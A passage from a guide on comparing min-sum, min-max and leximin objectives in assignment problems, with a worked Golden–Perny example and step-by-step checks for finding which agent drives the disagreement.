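These comparisons do not transfer well between data sets, so a planner should repeat them on their own assignment problem. The second Golden–Perny matrix, in which agent 1 dislikes every item, is an example.

1. Run min-sum, min-max and leximin with the same constraints. For each, record the worst entry, the total and the computing time, and take the total from the same vector as the worst entry. If the min-sum solution ranks above the leximin one under leximin, the leximin solver has not found the optimum. In the example, leximin lowers the worst entry from 10 to 9 and raises the total from 16 to 17, while a min-max solver may return a total as high as 36.

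2. Plot the three sorted vectors on one chart, with the worst entry on the left. If one curve is never above another and is below it somewhere, its assignment is better under leximin and has a lower total. If the curves cross, the planner has a real choice to make. In comp03, the leximin curve is lower for the 25 worst positions, level for the next six and higher for the nine after that. Most of those nine positions have a penalty of 2 instead of 0, which seems a small price for cutting the worst entry from 13 to 6.

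3. Identify the element that sets the worst case, and find out why. It may be a reviewer who bid on very few papers, a paper without a qualified reviewer or a household with tiny demand. Check whether its entry is bad in every assignment, as agent 1's is in the example. If so, a different scale, such as shortfall, may describe its situation better, and recruiting one more reviewer may help more than changing the objective.

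4. Rerun all three objectives without that element's entry. The agent should stay in the problem, because it still needs an item and competes for the same ones as everybody else. Without agent 1's entry, all three objectives give agents 2 to 5 items 1, 3, 4 and 2, at costs of 1, 2, 2 and 1. Agent 1 is left with item 5 at a cost of 10, which is the min-sum assignment. The whole disagreement is therefore about agent 1, and the planner only has to decide whether lowering that agent's cost from 10 to 9 justifies raising agent 4's from 2 to 4. If the objectives still disagree after the rerun, repeat the last two steps with the element that is now worst off.
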